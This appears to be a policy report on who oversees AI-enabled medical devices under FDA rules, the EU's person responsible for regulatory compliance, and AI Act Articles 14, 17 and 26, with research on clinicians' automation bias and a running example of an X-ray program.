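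The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It is not draft guidance and proposes no change of policy. Lenz counts 26 questions under five headings: risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, files on foundation models (large general-purpose models that device makers often buy in), and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves). None of the headings is about who inside a manufacturer should be in charge.

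Some of the questions still bear on it. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells FDA application services, describes them in detail. One is which changes to a generative device a manufacturer may handle within its own quality system. The more changes are handled there, the more depends on whoever in the company classifies and approves them. Another is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring. An agent might read every report the X-ray program drafts, which no radiologist has time to do, but a person would still have to set its alarm level and take responsibility for what it missed.

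If the X-ray program runs on another company's foundation model, that company may update the model overnight, changing the program without any action by the manufacturer. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates and respond to them. In 2024, Innolitics suggested that a manufacturer rerun a performance test every night. That would probably catch a large change, provided someone with the authority to switch the program off sees the result before the first patients of the day.

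The FDA is also considering reviews by independent clinicians, who would read a sample of real inputs and outputs after the device goes on sale. For testing before sale, it expects the experts who grade outputs to be independent of both the applicant and the developer of the underlying model, even when the grader is a language model. This is stricter than the SFDA, which asks for independence "as far as possible". These reviewers only grade outputs, and the manufacturer decides how to respond to a bad grade.

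The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one frozen version on one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics would gain from cheaper market entry for its clients, but its point about frozen versions is sound. Lenz is more doubtful, because the FDA has allowed for such exchanges before but been reluctant to make them, and the proposed controls after sale may need new legal powers.

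If the FDA did make the exchange, it would need to examine much more closely how companies organise themselves, because company staff are the first to see evidence from monitoring. Patients are already exposed by then, whereas evidence from before a sale arrives while the FDA can still refuse the product.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS also reported that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, has argued that the existing framework is "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI and that new rules could hinder progress unless someone first identifies a gap. On that view, there is no case yet for requiring an AI committee or officer. Any formal policy could be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance documents came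 years later. In the meantime, the FDA set policy through its decisions on individual products.

### Flexible principles and the inspector's problem

There are good reasons for principles not to prescribe an oversight structure. A small firm would struggle to fill a committee, and the right mix of expertise varies by product. N93 covers both insulin delivery systems and radiology software, and a diabetes specialist could contribute little to assessing chest X-rays. The technology also changes faster than the law. If a legislature had fixed the membership of an AI committee in 2020, it would probably not have included someone who understands how suppliers update foundation models.

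Inspectors would find N88's first principle harder to enforce than a duty to appoint someone. A company breaks that duty by leaving the post empty, which an inspector can establish in minutes. It is hard to see how a company could break the principle, short of employing only engineers and never talking to a clinician. If the maker of the X-ray program consulted a radiologist only once, during planning, an inspector might think that inadequate but have no rule to cite.

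Appointing a responsible person can also be a formality, and does not ensure that anyone will detect drift. The American rules partly address this through ISO 13485, which requires a company to document responsibilities. If the company's procedure requires a radiologist and a statistician to sign every change of threshold, an inspector can ask for the signatures. However, a vaguer procedure is safer for the company because it contains fewer specific requirements the company could violate.

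The FDA could correct much of this without prescribing any structure. It could ask each applicant which post-holder decides how to respond to a drift alarm, which one approves a retrained model, and who stands in when either is away. A firm with nine employees could answer in three lines, and an inspector could later check whether the answers were true.

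## The European Union's person responsible for regulatory compliance

The FDA lets a manufacturer decide who inside the company answers for an AI-enabled device, but the European Union requires the manufacturer to name someone. Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires every manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC). The rule is binding law and has applied since May 2021. It covers every kind of device sold in the EU, from sticking plasters to the X-ray program, including those sold by companies based elsewhere.

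According to Jury and Pinsi's white paper for the certification body BSI, *Person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, European regulators wanted companies to have a regulatory expert at hand and thought it important that this be an identified individual. The manufacturer enters the PRRC's name and contact details in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and must update them within a week of any change.

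Only manufacturers and their representatives in the EU need a PRRC. A hospital that buys the X-ray program doesn't need one, nor does a hospital that builds its own under the in-house exemption, which exempts it from Article 15. But a distributor that retrained the program on local films and sold the result under its own name would take on the manufacturer's obligations, including the duty to appoint a PRRC.

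The official interpretation of Article 15 is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), usually cited as MDCG 2019-7. The group consists of representatives of the member states and a chair from the European Commission. Its guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the national authorities that inspect companies also sit in the group, so a company that ignores the guidance takes a risk.

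### Who qualifies

A person can qualify for the post in two ways. The first is a degree, or a course that a member state recognises as equivalent, in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant scientific discipline, plus at least one year of professional experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. The second is four years of that experience, without a degree. Makers of custom-made devices may instead appoint someone with two years' experience in a relevant field of manufacturing.

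The Medical Device Coordination Group sets a stricter standard for experience than the wording of the regulation. The experience should be substantive, recent and related to EU requirements. A year spent filing documents or shadowing a specialist does not count. Someone who had prepared FDA applications for ten years would still have to show work on European rules. The manufacturer should keep the person's CV and certificates because an inspector may ask for them.

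Neither route requires knowledge of AI. A lawyer with a year's work on quality documents for surgical gloves could be the PRRC at the maker of the X-ray program, while a data scientist with a doctorate and ten years of building diagnostic models would first need a year of regulatory or quality work.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer should gather evidence that the PRRC is "capable of fulfilling the roles and obligations" in Article 15, and this might narrow the gap. An inspector could reasonably ask how a person who cannot follow a validation report can ensure that the company tested a retrained model properly. The company could reply that its PRRC has data scientists to consult, and the text does not clearly rule out that answer.

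### Employees, contractors and shared posts

The PRRC must be available "within" the manufacturer's organisation, which the Medical Device Coordination Group takes to mean an employee. In a corporate group, each company that is legally a manufacturer needs its own. The person should also work close to the manufacturing, which means inside the EU for manufacturers based there and outside it for others. It is unclear which location counts when software is written by a team spread across several countries.

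Small firms may use an outside PRRC, provided that the person is "permanently and continuously at their disposal". Under the guidance, this means that the person can do the job and respond in good time, but need not be on call day and night. The contract should state the person's qualifications and how the firm can reach that person.

This exception covers a large part of the industry. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90 per cent of it, and most of those employ fewer than 50 people, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. An AI company with 30 employees is therefore not a small enterprise if both its turnover and its balance sheet total exceed €10 million. However, a footnote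 in the guidance describes the firms outside the exception as having at least 50 employees, which leaves such a company in neither group. The definition that Article 15 refers to presumably prevails, so the company would have to employ its PRRC.

An outside PRRC can easily have too many clients, and the guidance sets no limit. A consultant who works 220 days a year for 20 manufacturers has 11 days for each. If a client updates its software every month, that leaves less than a day per release, even with no incidents to handle.

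Manufacturers outside the EU appoint an authorised representative inside it, and the representative needs a PRRC too. The Medical Device Coordination Group rules out the same person holding both posts, and a small manufacturer and its representative may not hire their PRRCs from the same outside firm. The aim is to add a level of scrutiny, but in practice the second PRRC makes sure that the representative carries out the tasks in its mandate, which is much less than a second review of the model.

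Several people may also share the role at one manufacturer, if the company sets out in writing who is responsible for what. For an AI company, this may be the most useful paragraph of Article 15. The guidance doesn't explain how to divide the work, but a regulatory specialist could handle the documentation and incident reports, while a data scientist with a year in quality management handles the release checks and surveillance. Each of them presumably has to meet the qualification rules. A drift alarm starts as a surveillance matter but may become a reportable incident, so the written allocation should specify when the data scientist must hand it over.

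### The five duties applied to machine learning

Article 15 lists five things that the PRRC must ensure, and its wording applies to any device. For the X-ray program, ensuring each one requires some understanding of how a model learns and fails.

The PRRC's first responsibility is to ensure that the company checks each device against its quality management system before release. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests that the PRRC audit or sample the evidence to check that the test reports are valid, that staff carried out every planned test, and that the documents are relevant and consistent as well as present.

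Suppose the company retrains the X-ray program and runs the old and new versions on the same 500 films that show disease. The new version catches 460, up from 450, but on the 40 films that come from bedridden patients it catches only 30, down from 36. Forty films are too few to be sure that the loss is real, but the drop is a good reason to test more films from bedridden patients before release. The report is complete but gives just the totals, so the PRRC will find the drop only by asking for results by patient group. The PRRC should also ask whether the test films were independent of the new training data.

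The second duty is to keep the technical documentation up to date, along with the declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the device meets the law. An engineer can change the threshold in a settings file from 0.5 to 0.6 in a few seconds. The program then flags fewer films and probably misses more tumours, but the documentation still describes the old behaviour. The PRRC needs to know that such a small edit can alter the product, and needs records that tie each version to its training data, threshold and test results. If a notified body was involved in approving the device, the manufacturer has to meet its duties to inform that body before it makes a change, so the PRRC needs to know about a retrained model before it is released.

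The third duty is post-market surveillance. Under the guidance, the PRRC should consider whether the surveillance system works and collects suitable data. With machine learning, this depends on which kinds of drift the data can reveal. A monitor that tracks image contrast and patients' ages can detect a new scanner, but it can't detect a new definition of a nodule, because the images stay the same. To detect that change, the company needs the correct answers from radiologists' final reports or later scans.

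Hospitals have to supply the final diagnoses, and some won't. If 40 hospitals use the program and only six, all university hospitals, return diagnoses, a lack of alerts from the monitor is weak evidence about the program's performance at the other 34. The PRRC should also know how long each site keeps its data, since Luis and colleagues lost part of their results to a 30-day limit. The PRRC doesn't have to build the monitor but does need to know what it cannot detect.

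The fourth duty covers reports to the authorities on serious incidents, on corrective actions such as recalls, and on trends. A trend report is due when a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose the program reads 1,000 films that show disease each month and normally misses 100. Chance typically moves that number by about ten either way, so 140 misses would be a statistically significant increase, but 108 would not.

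It is harder to decide how the law treats the 140 misses. An error rate that the manufacturer declared in advance may not count as an incident, but a rise above that rate may. If one of the extra misses is a serious incident, the manufacturer ordinarily has 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it, and less time if it involves a death. A data scientist who spends three weeks confirming the drift before telling the PRRC could cause the company to miss the deadline.

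The fifth duty applies to devices that a company is still testing on patients. Before the study, the PRRC ensures that the manufacturer issues a signed statement that the device meets the general safety and performance requirements, apart from the aspects under study, and that the manufacturer has taken every precaution with those aspects. If developers retrain the model halfway through the study, patients in the second half use a device that the statement did not cover, and the results mix two versions. The PRRC therefore has to know whether the model is frozen, including any part that a supplier hosts and can update.

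### How far the PRRC can delegate

Article 15 makes the PRRC responsible for "ensuring" these things, not for doing them personally, so data scientists can run the tests, operate the monitor and draft the reports. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the manufacturer should involve the PRRC in the relevant processes and pass on what the PRRC needs to know, such as any failure to meet requirements.

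The PRRC can't sensibly delegate the judgement of whether the evidence is good enough. If the PRRC signs because a data scientist said the model was fine, the signature adds no check on the evidence, and the data scientist may well have trained the model.

The PRRC can settle four questions before each retraining starts: what will change in the training data, how the team will keep the test films separate, which patient groups it will report on, and what result would stop the release. The last question matters most, because a team that already has a result it likes can make almost any number look acceptable. The PRRC probably needs some weeks of training, rather than a doctorate, to follow the answers and notice when one is missing. If the PRRC cannot judge an answer, a data scientist who did not work on the model can review it. A multidisciplinary committee could do the same job, but Article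 15 doesn't require one.

### Authority, independence and liability

Article 15 gives the PRRC no express right to stop a release. Under EU medicines law, a Qualified Person must certify each batch before it goes on sale. If the sales director ships a new version of the X-ray program over the PRRC's objection, the PRRC can point to the duty to ensure proper checks but has no veto. The guidance adds only that PRRCs should tell the manufacturer when they cannot meet their obligations. A company can give the PRRC a veto by making their approval a condition of release in its quality management system. Shipping without that approval would then break the company's own procedure, and an auditor can check whether the procedure was followed.

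The law is stronger on independence. The PRRC, whether an employee or a contractor, must "suffer no disadvantage" within the organisation for doing the job properly. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives dismissal and penalties as examples of disadvantage. This is useful protection for an employee who delays a launch, but less so for a consultant on a one-year contract, which the company can let lapse without giving a reason. Article 15 also does not separate the role from commercial interests. A start-up's founder can be its PRRC if qualified, and then has to check a release on which the company's next funding round depends.

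Article 15 sets no penalty for the PRRC. Member states set the penalties for breaking the Regulation, so the penalties a PRRC may face personally depend on national law and can differ between countries. Snitem's *Person responsible for regulatory compliance* (2021), a guide from the French trade association for device makers, has a separate section on penalties. The Medical Device Coordination Group states that the manufacturer remains responsible for demonstrating a device's conformity. This suggests that the company would be held responsible first, but it would not necessarily protect a PRRC who knowingly let a false document through.

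Little research on PRRCs seems to exist, so it is hard to say how the role works in practice. The European Commission has evaluated the device regulations as a whole, and its summary says they are strengthening safety and transparency, but at high and often disproportionate costs. Those findings can't separate the effect of the PRRC from that of stricter clinical evidence requirements or tougher audits. It would be useful to ask PRRCs how many manufacturers they serve, how often they have objected to a release, and what happened next. For AI, it would also be useful to ask whether they have ever seen their company's drift data. Without such data, the case for the role rests mainly on its design.

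### The changes proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations to make them simpler and cheaper to follow. The proposal would keep the PRRC but loosen the conditions for the role.

| Matter | Current law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | "Requisite expertise in the field of medical devices", with no further detail |
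| Micro and small manufacturers | An outside PRRC, permanently and continuously at their disposal | An outside PRRC at their disposal |
| Authorised representatives | A PRRC permanently and continuously at their disposal, with the same two routes to qualify | The same availability, without the two routes |
| PRRC's details in Eudamed | Open to the public | Closed to the public |
| Deadline for updating those details | One week | Two weeks |

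The five duties would change only in a cross-reference. The requirement to set out any division of the role in writing and the protection from disadvantage would stay the same.

The argument for the change is mostly about cost. The European Commission received 427 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025. Nearly half came from companies, about two-thirds of which were small or medium-sized. Many respondents considered compliance costs particularly disproportionate for smaller firms. The Commission estimates that the measures it could quantify would save more than €3 billion a year, but that total covers far more than Article 15. The estimate comes from a paper on cost savings because the Commission decided that the proposal did not need an impact assessment.

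AI companies have a better argument, which is that the new wording would let them choose a responsible person who understands the model. The current routes favor time spent in regulatory departments. Under the new wording, the maker of the X-ray program could appoint the data scientist who has worked on diagnostic models for ten years, if it could show that this experience amounts to expertise in medical devices.

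But the new wording would also make a bad appointment harder to challenge. An inspector can now ask for a degree certificate and proof of a year's work, and a company that has neither is plainly in breach. If the law asked only for "requisite expertise", the company could dispute what the job requires. The lawyer from the glove manufacturer would probably still qualify, as might someone with less experience. A small amendment could keep the benefit and avoid this problem by retaining a minimum of experience and adding that the PRRC's expertise must suit the technology of the company's devices.

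Consumer groups object to the change in availability. *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the PRRC be permanently available whatever the size of the company. This objection is fairly strong for AI, because drift can begin whenever a hospital changes a scanner, and patients are no safer when the manufacturer is small. The proposed change is also oddly uneven, because an authorised representative would still need a PRRC permanently and continuously at its disposal, while a small manufacturer would not, even though its PRRC is much closer to the model.

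Other parts of the proposal would make the PRRC's judgement more important. Notified bodies would have a smaller role in assessing low- and medium-risk devices, and some software would move to a lower risk class. Notified bodies would also have to distinguish between changes that need their approval, changes that only need to be reported to them, and changes that a manufacturer may make without telling them in advance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body would agree on a predetermined change control plan. The maker of the X-ray program might then retrain its model several times a year within an agreed plan, and for most of those releases the company's own check would be the only one before the new version was used on patients. It seems a mistake to loosen the rules on who performs that check while making these changes.

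The deadline for reporting serious incidents would also rise from 15 days to 30, unless they involved a public health threat, a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. That would give a company more time to establish whether a run of missed tumours came from drift or chance. Meanwhile, patients would keep using the same version unless the PRRC or someone else had the authority to switch it off.

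None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. On 8 December, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached political agreement on a compromise from the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026).

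TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing companies, criticizes the Council's position and warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association would rather offer lighter checks and lower costs to manufacturers that can demonstrate high quality. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from such checks, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, and until a new regulation takes effect, manufacturers must follow Article 15 as it stands.

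## Human oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act

European device law makes the manufacturer of the X-ray program appoint a PRRC, but it places few duties on the hospital that uses the program. The EU's AI Act, a general AI law that applies on top of the device rules, places duties on both. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the product so that people can oversee it. Article 17 requires a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what, and Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to suitable people. None of these articles creates a multidisciplinary committee or a named AI compliance officer. The Act is binding law, but these duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the EU may exempt devices from most of the Act before then.

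### When a device counts as high-risk

The three duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the current test has two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by device law, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a notified body's assessment before sale. The X-ray program meets both conditions because software that informs a diagnosis normally falls into Class IIa or higher, which requires a notified body's assessment.

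Class IIa is the second lowest of the four device classes, so a class IIa product can be fairly low-risk under device law and still be high-risk under the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't change the device's class.

Because the test depends on whether a notified body must assess the device, a change in device law can remove the AI duties. The European Commission's proposed revision of December 2025 would move some software to a lower class. Any program that ended up in Class I would normally need no notified body, and its maker would no longer have to follow Articles 14 and 17. A hospital that builds its own X-ray program under the in-house exemption also seems to fall outside the test, since no notified body assesses the program, even though no outside manufacturer checks the hospital's work.

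Medical AI can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which includes triaging emergency patients. A program that ranks people in an emergency department would be high-risk whatever its device class, unless it qualified for one of the Act's exceptions for minor tasks.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for AI in medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). For uses on the Annex III list, the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

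If the manufacturer put the X-ray program on the market before August 2028, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether this deadline covers systems sold to public hospitals.

This exception suits machine learning poorly. A program whose performance drifts for years could stay outside the Act because its design hasn't changed, while retraining it might bring it under the full set of duties. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the paperwork would have a reason not to retrain an ageing model.

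### Article 14 and the design of the product

Article 14 applies to the manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider. The European Commission's current online text, *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer can build the safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The safeguards must match the risk, the setting and how far the system acts by itself.

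The person overseeing the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the X-ray program they might look like this:

- understand what the program can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely, which would require showing the radiologist that it performs worse on films of bedridden patients
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing that a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of cancer, unless the manufacturer has calibrated it that way
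- ignore or reverse a flag in a particular case
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 sets requirements for the product. The manufacturer must supply a way to stop the program, but the article doesn't specify who at the hospital may use it. If only the IT department has the password and nobody there works on Friday evenings, the product may comply even though the radiologist on duty then can't switch it off.

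The requirement about automation bias is the hardest to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. Context would include a radiologist's workload, which the manufacturer doesn't control. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen, but would find it much harder to show that a radiologist reading the two-hundredth film of a shift was still aware of it.

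Article 14 requires more than one person to check a system's output in only one situation, when the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore considered requiring a second check, but they did not require one for diagnosis.

### Article 17 and the accountability framework

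The European Commission's *Article 17* is the closest the Act comes to regulating how a manufacturer organises itself. It lists thirteen things the quality management system must include, from data handling to incident reports. The last is an accountability framework, which must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each of the other twelve.

This requirement is more specific than the device rules, which require documented responsibilities but don't mention training data. The X-ray program maker's framework would have to cover who is responsible for labelling films, managing changes to the model, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An inspector who found that nobody had looked at the monitoring data for two months could start with that document.

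The company decides what to write in the accountability framework that Article 17 requires. It can assign a task to a job title, a department or several people at once, and Article 17 doesn't require those responsible to have qualifications, independence or the power to stop a release. Smaller companies can use a simpler system if they keep the same level of protection. A firm with nine employees could make one engineer responsible for most of the tasks, including both training the model and checking it.

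Standards and guidance may fill in some of this detail, though neither has the force of the Act. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, a draft European standard of October 2025 that turns Article 17 into controls a company can implement and audit. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers the same article and has about seven pages on the accountability framework.

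### Article 26 and the hospital

Article 26 matters most for organisational oversight in hospitals, because device law barely covers it. The AI Act's "deployer" is ordinarily the hospital itself, whereas the "user" in device law is the person operating the device, such as the radiologist.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A person may have some of these but lack others. For example, a junior radiologist may have the training but no authority to switch the program off, and a head of department may have the authority but no hours set aside for the work. The Act doesn't define any of these four terms or require the hospital to send anyone's name to a regulator. It also leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the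 manufacturer's oversight measures.

A hospital could therefore comply by assigning every radiologist to oversee the AI on the films they read, but then perhaps nobody would monitor how often it flags films across the department.

Other parts of Article 26 make that arrangement risky. The hospital must monitor the program according to the manufacturer's instructions. If it has reason to think the program may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authority, and suspend its use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the manufacturer. Someone has to decide when there is enough reason for concern, and a hospital that hasn't chosen that person in advance may act days late.

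The hospital must also keep the system-generated logs it controls for at least six months. That rule would have saved the data that Luis and colleagues lost only if the records counted as the X-ray software's own logs and the hospital controlled them.

EU device law requires manufacturers to have a named person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC), and EU data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The AI Act has no similar requirement. A manufacturer may give the AI work to its PRRC, and a hospital may set up a committee, as some hospitals elsewhere have done, but the Act doesn't require either.

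### Fitting the duties into device procedures

A manufacturer could reasonably worry about needing two quality systems and two technical files for one product. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board addressed this concern in joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, published on 19 June 2025 according to Sobande (2025). The guidance is a non-binding set of questions and answers.

Its main advice is to use existing procedures. OpenRegulatory explains that manufacturers can put the AI Act's controls into their quality management system, technical documentation, conformity assessment and post-market surveillance, as long as they still meet both laws in full. The Act itself also allows this. MedNet's *FAQ on Interplay* lists human oversight among the elements to add, along with data governance, record-keeping and transparency.

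For the X-ray program, the company might add a step to its existing release procedure in which someone checks that radiologists can understand the score and override a flag. It might also add a category to its complaints procedure for cases in which a reader followed a wrong output. The accountability framework could be an extra column in the table of responsibilities that the company already keeps under ISO 13485.

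This is sensible, and it avoids a second set of unread documents. But it also makes the AI duties depend on how well the existing system works. If the PRRC signs releases without understanding the test results, adding a line about human oversight to the form won't help much.

### The proposal to move devices within the Act

Annex I of the Act lists, in two sections, the product laws that govern the products whose AI the Act covers. The full duties apply to high-risk products in Section A, which includes medical devices. Little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, beyond the test for high-risk status and some final provisions. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B.

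After such a move, Articles 14, 17 and 26 would no longer apply directly to a device that was high-risk only because of device law. Some of their content could still apply through rules made under device law. For products already in Section B, the Commission has to take certain AI Act requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product's own law. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Articles 17 or 26, which are in a different part of the Act.

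Even if devices stay in Section A, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit some of the manufacturer's duties where device law gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary rules by 2 August 2027.

| Provision | Who has the duty | If devices stay in Section A | If devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, design for oversight | Manufacturer | The Commission may limit it | Could return through device law |
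| Article 17, accountability framework | Manufacturer | The Commission may limit it | Device law's own quality rules and the PRRC remain |
| Article 26, assigned oversight | Hospital | Applies in full from August 2028 | Device law has no close equivalent |

The industry argues that the move would avoid duplication. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the medical technology trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. Device law already requires the maker to show that the software is clinically valid and to monitor it after sale, so the association argues that a separate process for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. It insists that the move would not reduce oversight.

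That is fairly persuasive for manufacturers, but the example doesn't cover hospitals. If Article 26 no longer applied and nothing replaced it, no EU rule aimed at medical AI would require a hospital to choose competent overseers for the X-ray program or give them time for the work. If lawmakers move devices to Section B, they could avoid this by copying the hospital's duties into device law. The duties for an emergency triage system on the Annex III list would remain either way, so hospitals would have one set of rules for some AI devices and another for the rest.

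Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move devices to Section B as part of the Omnibus negotiations, Medical Device Network reported. The Council wanted the two laws to apply in parallel, and MedTech Europe acknowledged in May that the Council had prevailed. Taylor Wessing expected the argument to continue in the revision of the device rules (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026).

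In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against taking devices out of the AI Act "im Windschatten" (in the slipstream) of the wider reform. The association later complained about weaker AI requirements in the Council's December position, which suggests that the Council has moved at least some way towards the Commission. Until a revision becomes law, medical devices remain in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

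### Whether an assigned person catches errors

Articles 14 and 26 are based on the assumption that a competent person who can see a wrong output will often reject it. Researchers have tested this assumption by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21).

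The trial is small. Nobody in it worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other group rather than from the errors doing harm. Still, the doctors often accepted the advice even though they were free to reject it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in radiology. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with and without software that marks possible aneurysms. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. These false marks made the radiologists suspect an aneurysm significantly more, and the inexperienced ones recommended more intensive follow-up. With the software, the least experienced group took 164 seconds per scan instead of 228, and the most experienced took 118 instead of 154. Hospitals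 buy such software partly to save this time, but readers could also use it to check the software's output.

Automation bias does not always have a large effect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7 per cent, but the experts did better overall with the AI than without it. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make them more serious.

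All three studies took place outside ordinary care, and the readers probably met wrong advice more often than they would at work. This could bias the results in either direction, because people who see many errors may become suspicious and people who see one a month may stop looking. The studies don't show how many patients automation bias harms, but they are good evidence that assigning a qualified person to check an output does not guarantee a reliable check.

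### What this means for checks by the organisation

If a radiologist sees the X-ray program's flag before judging the image, the hospital can't treat the radiologist's agreement as independent confirmation that the program was right. To learn how often the program misleads radiologists, the hospital needs to compare some readings made with the output hidden with readings made with it visible. The comparison would also help to explain a rise in acceptance like the one that Luis and colleagues observed.

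Reading a random sample of new films in this way is inefficient. In the screening population where one person in fifty has the disease, the program misses one diseased film in ten, and only about one unflagged film in 440 shows disease, so a sample of 500 unflagged films would contain roughly one miss. The hospital would do better to test readers on stored films with known answers, including perhaps 50 that the program got wrong, and count how many of those errors they catch. Someone has to choose the films, find the reading time and decide what result would lead to retraining or to switching the program off. Article 26 doesn't assign these tasks to anyone, though it gives the hospital a reason to do them.

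Managers may have the same weakness. A committee that sees only a green light on a dashboard could trust it as readily as a radiologist trusts a flag, although none of these experiments tested committees. Whoever oversees the program would be wise to look at some of the underlying cases as well.

### Better training and better screens

Defenders of the Act's approach can reply that automation bias is a problem of design and training, and that Articles 14 and 26 require work on both. Some evidence supports the point about design. In an experiment reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. The supposed AI results were wrong on twelve films, including four on which they missed disease. The radiologists missed about 3 per cent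 of these missed-disease cases without AI and 33 per cent when the AI had wrongly called the film normal. When the software also drew a box around suspicious areas on the films it did flag, they missed 21 per cent.

Readers missed fewer cases with the box, but still about seven times as many as they did without AI. The study used only four films, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they held for the X-ray program, which misses ten of every hundred diseased films, readers would miss about three of those ten without the box, two with it, and fewer than one if they had never seen the program's output. The program would also help readers with some of the other ninety, so this is not its net effect.

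The evidence on training is less encouraging. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the wrong advice still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Practice with feedback on cases where the software is wrong might work better than a general course.

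The Omnibus also relaxed the Act's general training requirement. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary training. A hospital could show that they do by testing whether they catch the system's mistakes, rather than by keeping a certificate on file.

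## Clinical safety officers in England

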